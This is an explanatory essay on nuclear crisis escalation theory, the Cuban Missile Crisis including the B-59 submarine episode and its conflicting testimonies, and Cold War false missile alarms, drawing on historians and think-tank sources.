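# Crisis escalation and trigger events in nuclear history, and what they imply for AI and war

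## What makes a crisis between nuclear powers escalate?

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which governments that hold nuclear weapons see a serious chance of war with one another. Nine states hold such weapons today. Nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but there have been repeated crises, including over Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir. The first theorists of what makes these crises worse wrote during the Cold War, mostly in the United States and with the Soviet Union in mind, and strategists still use their terms.

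Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes it as crossing a threshold that matters to at least one participant. The threshold may matter to only one side, so a government can cross it without knowing it exists. HCSS's *Back to the Brink* distinguishes vertical escalation, in which hostilities intensify, from horizontal escalation, in which they spread to new places or domains. Both kinds tend to lead to further escalation, because once a crisis has started, not losing becomes a goal in its own right.

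A trigger event is the incident that sets off a crisis or a new step in it, while a cause is whatever made the parties ready to fight. In 1914 the trigger was the murder of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) wrote that Austria and Germany attacked largely because they thought the status quo was unstable and events were moving against them. A government that believes this may well find another occasion for war if the first one never arrives, so a trigger often explains when a war started better than why.

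### Four kinds of escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), in the summary by Small Wars Journal, deals with deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Unauthorised escalation makes a fourth kind.

Deliberate escalation occurs when a government knowingly raises the stakes, as the United States did when it sent troops to Lebanon in 1958. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the act affects the other side in a way nobody intended or foresaw. For example, a navy might sink a submarine to protect its convoys, and the enemy might conclude that an attack on its nuclear deterrent has begun. Accidental escalation results from an error, a malfunction or an event that nobody ordered. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) mentions an exercise in which Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters for American nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted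 a practice launch order as a real one. If a crew had acted on it, the escalation would have been accidental. Unauthorised escalation occurs when somebody acts deliberately but without permission, as when a commander about to be overrun fires a tactical nuclear weapon against orders.

How often leaders lose control of a crisis is debatable. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but finds few historical conflicts that began without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair warning against assuming that wars start without leaders' decisions. But it is weaker evidence of leaders' control than it seems, because they can authorise every step towards a war they did not want when they took the first one.

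### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's slope

The strategist Herman Kahn thought of escalation as a series of choices. In *On Escalation*, first published in 1965, Kahn (2010) arranged them as a ladder with forty-four rungs. The lowest rung is the "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously (The Harvard Crimson, 1965). The highest is "spasm war", in which a state fires everything it has. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. They include the first use of a nuclear weapon, the first attack on the other power's homeland and the first attack on its cities. These thresholds are conspicuous enough for two enemies to recognise without having negotiated them, which makes them natural places to stop.

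Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) gives two reasons that even a calm government might escalate: backing down may look riskier than going on, and a side that is losing at the present level may prefer a different one. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises the Cold War literature, with Kahn as its example, for relying heavily on rational choice, which may be scarce once someone has used a nuclear weapon. Kahn called his escalation ladder a scenario generator and did not offer it as a forecast. In the same passage, reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, he suggested an elevator in a seven-floor department store as an equally good image. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, Kahn treated escalation as probably uncontrollable in his 1960 book, but changed his mind after the Cuban crisis ended peacefully in 1962, which suggested that leaders could manage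 at least the early steps.

Thomas Schelling, an economist, doubted that anyone had that much control, and he based a theory of threats on that doubt. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) starts from the problem that nuclear threats are hard to believe. Carrying one out would ruin the threatener too, so the opponent has reason to think it's a bluff. Saying "we may retaliate" is worse, because it admits that the choice is still open.

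Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state takes a step, such as putting troops in the enemy's path, that could lead to general war even if nobody decides to start one. A false alarm, panic, a misread move or an officer using delegated authority could set it off. For the threat to work, the opponent needs to believe only that neither government can be sure of preventing the war, not that the other government would choose suicide.

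Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. Saying "Row, or I'll tip us both over" convinces nobody, but rocking the boat may. He imagines exposing both sides to a 1 per cent chance of disaster for every week that the opponent refuses to comply. That may be bearable for one week, but over a year the chance reaches about 41 per cent (1 − 0.99^52), so the tactic makes sense only where the other side can give way quickly. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, the brink is a curved slope that gets steeper irregularly, where nobody can tell how much more dangerous the next step will be, rather than a cliff edge where someone decides whether to jump.

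The drawback is that the threat works only to the extent that war might really happen, since a risk that leaders fully controlled would frighten no one. Kahn, by contrast,Thought annihilation by accident was unlikely but that nations might still choose to escalate all the way, according to the publisher's summary of *On Escalation*. Most real crises probably involve both choice and chance, since leaders choose a step but do not control everything that follows from it.

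### Why precautions look like threats

Schelling and Kahn wrote chiefly about governments that pressure one another on purpose. Two governments that want only to keep what they have can also end up in a crisis, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, called this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and trade, whatever the British intended.

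In the spiral model, one state arms for defence and assumes that everyone knows its purpose. Its rival sees new weapons, cannot verify the purpose, and arms as well. The first state reasons that only an aggressor would object to defensive weapons, so it takes the rival's reaction as proof of hostility and arms further. Jervis found this reasoning in the US Senate in 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered possible objections to the NATO treaty with the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

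Jervis was careful to say that not every conflict is a spiral. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of how they understood 1914, treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and their concessions helped to ruin Europe. A concession that calms a frightened government encourages a predatory one, so a leader needs to know which kind they are facing. Often they can't know at the time, and Jervis thought that a state's intentions might be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception and distinguish these from "tragic" spirals, which come from security competition itself. Better information would help with spirals of misperception but might do nothing for tragic ones.

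How dangerous a crisis becomes depends on what a state could gain by attacking first. A first strike is meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. When both sides are confident that they could launch a second strike, neither gains by attacking first, even if it fears an attack. Strategists call this crisis stability. Without it, a state may attack only because it fears being attacked, which is called pre-emption. Schelling compares this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

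### When conventional war reaches nuclear forces

A second strike depends on weapons that the enemy cannot find, above all missiles on submarines. Barry Posen argued that a conventional war could threaten these weapons even if nobody planned a nuclear attack. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) examines this risk on NATO's northern flank. The book *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) develops the argument that nuclear escalation could naturally accompany conventional fighting on land, at sea or in the air.

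A conventional war between nuclear powers can escalate without anyone making a mistake or disobeying an order, because ordinary military operations can threaten nuclear forces. Soviet missile submarines operated largely in the Barents Sea, close to NATO territory in northern Norway. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *US maritime strategy*, warned that NATO operations there could endanger the submarines along with naval bases and parts of the Soviet early-warning system. American naval plans in the 1980s went further and included hunting those submarines during the conventional phase of a war. Such losses would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons for retaliation and less warning of further attacks. In a CIMSEC interview, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen said that such attacks amounted to the start of a campaign against Soviet nuclear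 forces, and that Soviet leaders might have used nuclear weapons to warn the United States off.

Naval writers disagreed at the time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nonnuclear Warfare* (1987) stressed the large military value of destroying a ship full of warheads, and noted that the Soviet Union's declared policy was to attack Western missile submarines. That policy makes it less likely that similar attacks would have surprised Moscow, but it does little to show that Moscow would have accepted the losses. NATO and the Soviet Union never fought, so no evidence settles the matter. The problem persisted after the Cold War. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* points to newer non-nuclear technologies, particularly American ones, that can threaten an opponent's nuclear forces or appear to.

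### From missile warning to launch order

Leaders most fear losing their weapons after a report that missiles are already in the air. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* puts the flight time to the United States at about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and about 15 for missiles from submarines stationed nearby. Blair's timetable for the American response to a Russian launch follows.

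| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
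| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Crews check the codes, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

The president alone decides. Blair writes that advisers who reach the conference in time only listen unless the president asks for their views. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. But the radar evidence arrives while the president is already deliberating, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) notes that a president under such pressure might order a launch before it comes. If an approaching missile is of a type that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, no sensor can detect which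 one it has.

Estimates of the time left for the decision vary. Blair's timetable allows about seven minutes after the briefing, and Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates of less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time officers need to establish that an attack is real. NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* gives 18 to 28 minutes, but that covers both warning and decision. All these estimates assume a flight of about half an hour. If a submarine missile landed after 15 minutes, the American missiles in Blair's sequence would leave their silos seven minutes too late.

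The pressure to decide quickly comes from launch on warning, the option of firing missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. The National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) includes a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that favoured the option as an answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Its documents also show such postures entering official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Supporters argue that silos are fixed targets, and that an attacker who expects to find them empty gains less by striking. Critics, including *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, reply that most American warheads are on submarines at sea, which such an attack cannot reach, so deterrence no longer needs a quick launch from land. A president can choose to wait, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

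Knight-Boyle considers a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely because of locks on the weapons, authentication codes and keys that several people must turn together. These safeguards check whether an order is genuine, so they would not stop a launch that a president ordered because of a false alarm.

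## How close did the Cuban Missile Crisis come to nuclear war?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from the US coast. The two governments confronted each other for thirteen days and then made a deal. Historians agree on most of what happened but not on how close the crisis came to nuclear war, partly because some ask whether somebody might have fired a nuclear weapon and others ask whether the two governments would then have escalated to general nuclear war. There is much stronger evidence for the first possibility than for the second.

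### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed deploying nuclear missiles in Cuba to his colleagues in May 1962. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, thinks the most important of his several motives were to improve the balance of missiles and to defend Cuba. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from home, but more than 500 shorter-range ones that could reach Europe. Moving some of those to Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads that could reach American targets.

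Khrushchev also expected, with reason, that the United States would invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and in 1962 American forces practised removing a Caribbean dictator called Ortsac, Castro spelled backwards. Khrushchev also resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and reasoned that if he had to live with those, President John F. Kennedy would have to live with missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, and historians have largely dropped the early suspicion of Kennedy's advisers that he wanted to trade the missiles for a Western withdrawal from the city.

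If Khrushchev's main aim was to defend Cuba, he went about it badly. Several of his aides and some Cuban officials urged him to announce a defence treaty and send conventional forces openly. Morgan argues that this might have deterred an invasion, whereas secret missiles aimed at American cities gave the United States a reason to invade. In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok use Soviet military documents to argue that the operation was a badly planned gamble. The commander of the Soviet missile forces told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who flew over the sites in July saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart, too far apart to hide missiles, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

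Kennedy's attempt at deterrence also backfired. Republicans were attacking him for timidity over Cuba, and on 4 September he publicly warned of grave consequences if the Soviet Union put offensive weapons there. The missiles were already on their way, and Khrushchev responded to the warning by adding more tactical nuclear weapons to the shipment.

### Six days in secret

The first missiles reached Cuba on 9 September. American U-2 spy planes might have photographed them within a week, but senior officials had just stopped flights over the middle of the island because China had shot down a Taiwanese U-2 with the kind of anti-aircraft missile that Cuba was receiving. The pause lasted five weeks. A U-2 photographed the missiles on 14 October, and Kennedy heard about them on the morning of the 16th.

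Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret for six days while he argued over the response with an executive committee of advisers. At first he favoured an air strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted a strike followed by an invasion, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told him that a blockade was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. LeMay was sure the Soviet Union would not retaliate, but Kennedy believed Khrushchev would have to respond if American bombs killed Russians.

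Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, later recalled an exchange that shows how far ahead the advocates of a strike had thought. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, wanted to bomb the missile sites at once. Asked how the Soviet Union would respond, he said it would destroy the American missiles in Turkey, and the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen after that, he said he hoped cooler heads would prevail.

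Kennedy began to favour a naval blockade, which would kill nobody at the outset and leave an air strike available. On 21 October the head of Tactical Air Command told him that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the long-range missiles. The Soviet plan provided for 36 medium-range missiles with one-megaton warheads, and a strike on all 36 with that success rate would have left about two to four. Kennedy announced the blockade on television the next evening.

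The blockade could not remove the missiles that had already arrived. Morgan discusses a study of the committee's recorded conversations by the sociologist David Gibson, who found that nobody made a convincing case that the blockade would force Khrushchev to withdraw them. The members reached agreement partly because they stopped talking about some of the risks, such as having to bomb missiles that had become operational in the meantime. Even so, the six days mattered, because Kennedy might well have chosen the air strike if he had had to decide on the first day. A president who receives warning of a missile attack has only minutes to decide.

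Khrushchev had less time than Kennedy, because he learned only on 22 October that Kennedy knew about the missiles. He used it mostly to pull back. He ordered ships carrying weapons to turn around, including those carrying 24 intermediate-range missiles, and Moscow forbade its commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without further orders.

### The alert and its accidents

American forces around the world went to DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness, on 22 October. Two days later Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for imminent war. Its commander, General Thomas Power, addressed his forces over an uncoded radio link, so Soviet listeners could hear him. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, declared a joint alert on 23 October, although Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban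 Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, considers the Pact's role in the crisis negligible.

The American military alert during the crisis was meant to deter a surprise attack, but it also caused accidents, which the political scientist Scott Sagan found in American military records while researching his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. He set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

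The next day the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a missile from Vandenberg, its test base in California. By then it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles there. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have had trouble telling the test from an attack.

On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida near Tampa. Nothing exploded. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite came over the horizon.

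None of these errors came very near to starting a war. People caught each one within minutes, or the predicted explosion did not occur, and no president would have ordered a strike because of the Duluth incident. Sagan was concerned that safety measures had failed in ways their designers had not foreseen, and that the alert had created new ways for them to fail. The Volk Field pilots, for example, would have taken off to look for Soviet bombers while American bombers were also in the air.

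### 27 October: two spy planes

The worst day for both leaders was Saturday 27 October, when forces on each side did things their governments had not ordered.

Khrushchev had forbidden his troops in Cuba to fire at U-2s, for fear of provoking an American attack. Around midday an anti-aircraft crew in the east of the island was tracking one and worried that its photographs would guide the invasion they expected. When they called headquarters, the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, was out, so his deputy, General Grechko, gave permission to fire. The crew shot the plane down, killing Major Rudolf Anderson. The Soviet defence minister later told Pliyev that the decision had been "too hasty", but punished nobody. In 2022 Russia declassified the minister's report to Khrushchev on the incident, along with other papers that the Wilson Center has published in English.

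In Washington, the U-2 shootdown looked like Moscow's decision. The Joint Chiefs assumed it was a deliberate escalation, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy had said earlier that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, the United States would attack the battery responsible, but he now declined to do so. If he had ordered the attack, American aircraft would have killed Soviet soldiers in response to an act Khrushchev had prohibited, on the day Khrushchev was offering terms.

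The other U-2 was collecting air samples near the North Pole, where the pilot's compass was unreliable and the northern lights dazzled him. He flew some 300 miles into Soviet airspace over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down. American F-102 fighters went up from Alaska to protect him, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. The Joint Chiefs had ordered the fighters up without knowing this. The two groups of fighters never met, and the U-2 got home. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

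Castro, who was also convinced that an invasion was coming, wrote to Moscow that if it came, the Soviet Union should use its nuclear weapons to remove the American danger forever. The letter added to Khrushchev's alarm, and he later told his ambassador in Havana that it had helped push him into accepting Kennedy's terms.

### What happened on B-59

That evening American destroyers and aircraft were surrounding a Soviet submarine, B-59, in the Sargasso Sea. It was one of four diesel submarines sent to Cuba. The US Navy did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. In an extract from *Nuclear Folly* (2021) posted on Marginal Revolution, the historian Serhii Plokhy puts the warhead at 10 kilotons, enough to destroy or cripple the ships around the submarine.

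The Navy dropped practice depth charges, which are loud but do little damage, to signal B-59 to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals on 24 October, but the Soviet captains later told interviewers that they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012). Some American sailors, irritated at having only practice charges, packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that they sank further and exploded beside the hull. Inside the submarine, the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and did not know whether war had begun.

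What Savitsky did next depends on the witness. He died without leaving an account of his own.

| Witness | Where he was | Did Savitsky order the nuclear torpedo made ready? | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of the radio-intercept group | On board, below | Yes, under water | He calmed down, consulted two officers and decided to surface |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not on board | Yes, on the surface, but the order never reached the torpedo officer | A blocked ladder, then Vasily Arkhipov |
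| Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff | In the conning tower with Savitsky | He does not mention it | Savitsky recovered his sight and saw that the plane was firing past them |
| Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer, and Viktor Mikhailov, a navigation officer | On board, below | Yes, under water and again on the surface | He changed his mind; on the surface, Arkhipov noticed an American signal |

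Orlov's version made the story famous. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes Savitsky shouting, while the submarine was under water, that the war might have started already and that he and his crew would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. In Ketov's version, B-59 had already surfaced when an American plane flew over with searchlights. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder, and Arkhipov, who could see that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back.

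The two accounts can both be true, since Leonenko and Mikhailov, whose memories Peace News retells from Plokhy's book, remembered both moments. But they differ greatly from Ketov on how far the second order got. In Ketov's telling, the jam on the ladder stops Savitsky from going below, so nobody there hears the order. In Leonenko's, Savitsky gets down and the crew starts preparing the torpedo for firing at the destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer gets stuck behind him, and Arkhipov, still on the bridge, sees the *Cony*'s apology for the plane and shouts down to stop.

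Arkhipov was the only one of the five who saw what passed between the two men in the tower. In his 1997 Moscow talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he doesn't mention a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. He says the searchlights blinded Savitsky so badly that Savitsky could not give any orders. He says "That is war" of a hypothetical in which the captain dives by instinct after the first burst of fire and nobody stops to ask whether the plane was aiming at them.

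He had reasons to be discreet. His 1997 talk answered a 1995 newspaper article, based on Orlov's memories, that he thought was meant to disgrace the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' draft report on the voyage, written in December 1962, does not mention the incident either. The National Security Archive (2022) takes this as a sign that they wanted to keep it secret, and reads the talk as implicit confirmation that something serious happened. That is plausible, though silence is weak evidence for any particular version. Three men who were on board remembered Savitsky calling for the torpedo, so he probably did at least once, but all three spoke decades later and none of them was in the tower.

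The witnesses disagree even about what the plane did. Arkhipov counted more than 300 shells from automatic cannon, and Mikhailov remembered tracer bullets. Gary Slaughter, signalling from the *Cony*, remembered the plane dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs. Their flashes could look like an attack to a man coming up from a dark submarine.

None of the five accounts contains a vote. Orlov says only that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, before deciding to surface, and in Ketov's account there was no time for a vote. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, and two said yes but Arkhipov said no. Arms Control Wonk (2010) called this the most important vote in the history of the nuclear age. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* tells a similar story, but concedes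 that the details are controversial.

A captain may well have needed other officers' agreement to launch a nuclear torpedo. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive, who interviewed Ketov, says that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch. But the captains also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, and the written orders that Arkhipov quoted cover conventional weapons. It is unclear how these rules fitted together, or whether an exhausted crew that believed it was at war would have followed them.

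Historians have become more cautious about the episode. Morgan concludes that B-59 was not quite as close to firing as people once thought, and The National Interest's *Exposed* notes that the warhead needed preparation before use. But Savranskaya (2005) argued in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once. Arkhipov's presence was also luck, since he could have sailed on any of the four submarines. He deserves credit for calming a frightened captain, but four decades of secrecy and twenty years of retelling have made the story neater than the events were.

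### The deal

Meanwhile, Kennedy's committee was trying to answer two letters. In the first, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In the second, which reached the committee on Saturday morning, he also wanted the Jupiters out of Turkey. Kennedy's advisers suspected that hardliners in Moscow had written the second letter. Scholars now agree that Khrushchev wrote both, and that he added the demand about Turkey after reading an American newspaper column that proposed the exchange.

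Most of the committee wanted to accept the first letter and ignore the second. Kennedy kept raising the Jupiters, which were obsolete. He thought giving them up would let Khrushchev present the outcome as a success. In his formal reply, Kennedy offered only the promise not to invade. But after the committee broke up at 7.45 that evening, he told a few advisers that he would also secretly promise to remove the Jupiters in four or five months. His brother Robert took the offer to the Soviet ambassador and asked for an answer within a day. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday 28 October.

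Kennedy had apparently prepared a further concession. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, said in 1987 that on the Saturday night Kennedy had arranged for the UN secretary-general, if needed, to propose a public trade in which both sides would withdraw missiles. Kennedy would then accept it. Some historians doubt Rusk's memory. If he was right, Kennedy was willing to accept considerable political damage to avoid war.

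The leaders had no direct line to each other until the following year. Khrushchev had his second letter read out on Radio Moscow because that was quicker than sending it.

Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years, and some of his advisers lied about it, occasionally to Congress. Early books by his associates said his firmness made the Soviets back down. That account is misleading about how the crisis ended because it leaves out half of what he offered.

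### What Washington did not know

Kennedy's advisers were discussing air strikes and an invasion of Cuba as the next steps if the deal failed, but they did not know what an invading force would face there.

The Soviet Union had sent 164 nuclear warheads to Cuba. Sixty were for missiles that could reach the United States, and American officials rightly assumed that some of these had arrived, though they never found the storage sites. The other 104 were for tactical weapons: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, 6 for coastal defence missiles and 6 bombs for aircraft. American planes had photographed some of the launchers for these weapons. On 26 October the director of the CIA showed Kennedy a picture of a Luna and said it might have a nuclear warhead. Nobody followed this up. American officials learned of the tactical warheads only in 1992, when a Soviet general mentioned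 them at a conference in Havana, astonishing Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former secretary of defence.

Some of these weapons targeted the American naval base at Guantánamo, where about 5,000 marines were stationed. A Soviet unit had placed three cruise missiles with 14-kiloton warheads near the base. The warheads had no locks, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have launched the missiles.

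Historians disagree on whether Pliyev, the Soviet commander, could have ordered a tactical nuclear attack himself. Morgan writes that Pliyev at first had authority to use tactical weapons against a landing. Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, traces this claim to a draft order of 8 September that nobody signed or sent, and concludes that Pliyev probably never had that authority. Radchenko seems to have the stronger case about formal authority, but the lack of it might not have prevented an attack, since the men who shot down Anderson's plane also acted without authority.

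### How near was it?

Morgan makes the fullest case that war was near. He believes that without the settlement of 28 October, Kennedy would have ordered air strikes and an invasion, since he had told the military to be ready by the 29th or 30th. Soviet troops, outnumbered about ten to one in conventional forces, would then have had strong reasons to use tactical nuclear weapons, with or without orders from Moscow, and the United States would probably have replied in kind. Others reach similar conclusions. According to The American Scholar's *Saved By Accident*, the historian Martin Sherwin rejected the view that sensible leaders resolved the crisis by compromise. Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, repeats Kennedy's private estimate that the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and even, and thinks that nothing discovered since suggests a lower chance.

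Radchenko is sceptical that the crisis came close to nuclear war. He finds no sign in the Soviet records that Khrushchev considered a nuclear strike from Cuba. When Castro suggested one, Khrushchev was horrified. He had lost a son in the Second World War and thought nuclear war suicidal. Kennedy, also a veteran, had recently read a history of the blunders that led to war in 1914. Radchenko quotes another historian's view that the chance of the Soviet submarine B-59 starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". He adds that no one can measure "the brink", and that historians have an incentive to be dramatic about it.

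Radchenko argues convincingly that neither leader wanted war and that both gave ground to avoid it. This makes a deliberate nuclear attack unlikely, but it is a weaker answer to Morgan, whose argument depends on how frightened officers in Cuba would have acted during an invasion. Major Anderson was shot down over Cuba despite Khrushchev's aversion to war. Morgan does accept that escalation from a battlefield in Cuba to strikes on the American and Soviet homelands was less likely than the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

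How close the crisis came to nuclear war depends largely on whether Kennedy would have invaded Cuba. He was preparing an invasion, but if Rusk was right, he would probably have first offered a public deal in which both sides withdrew missiles. That would have taken more days, with American planes still flying over Soviet anti-aircraft crews who had already fired once without permission.

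## How have false alarms of missile attack arisen, and what stopped them?

The false report of a missile heading for Florida in October 1962 was one of many such alarms. Designers make warning systems sensitive so that they don't miss a real launch, but sensitive systems also react to other hot or moving things. Computers and communication lines also introduce errors. American duty officers held 78 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 more in the first half of 1980, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater.

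Officers dismissed nearly all of these warnings at the first of three levels, a call between command posts. The second level, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders, and the third would have brought in the president. By October 1980, the second had met four times since the start of 1979, and the third had never met.

Five false alarms have become the standard cases.

| Alarm | Fault | What operators saw | Forces that moved | How long it lasted |
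|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | A large missile attack | None known | Minutes |
| United States, November 1979 | Simulated attack data on live displays | About 1,400 missiles | Ten fighters and the president's command aircraft | Under 6 minutes |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | Bomber crews started engines; one command aircraft took off | 32 minutes |
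| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Sunlight reflected into a satellite's sensors | Five missiles | None known | Minutes |
| Russia, January 1995 | A launch notice that never reached radar crews | One missile off Norway | Disputed | Minutes |

### Moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule, Greenland, that had been working for only a few days reported a large missile attack from the direction of the Soviet Union. It had detected the moon rising over Norway.

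A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to come back. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the Thule radar had sent out more pulses. The radar matched the echo to one of these later pulses, so it placed the moon thousands of miles away instead of hundreds of thousands. Its designers had not allowed for echoes from that far away.

The report went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Its deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made it an unlikely time for the Soviet Union to attack the United States. No warheads landed, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that officers quickly realized the report was false. Nothing suggests that any bombers took off.

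Slemon had to rely on his sense of whether an attack was plausible. He had no satellite data to check the radar's report against, because the United States had no infrared warning satellites until about a decade later. His approach worked in a quiet week when the Soviet leader was in Manhattan, but the same reasoning would have been much less reassuring during the Cuban crisis two years later.

### The attack that was a test

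By 1979 NORAD was combining data from US satellites and radars in computers under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November that year, the displays there showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Unlike earlier false warnings, this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). It also appeared at more than one site, so it did not look like a local glitch.

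The attack looked realistic because it came from software written to simulate one. NORAD was using the software to test its computers, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

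Ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. The president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, told President Jimmy Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown's top-secret report, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Carter's national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm*, drew on the commands' own information. It is probably the better evidence, although Brown had reason to defend his department.

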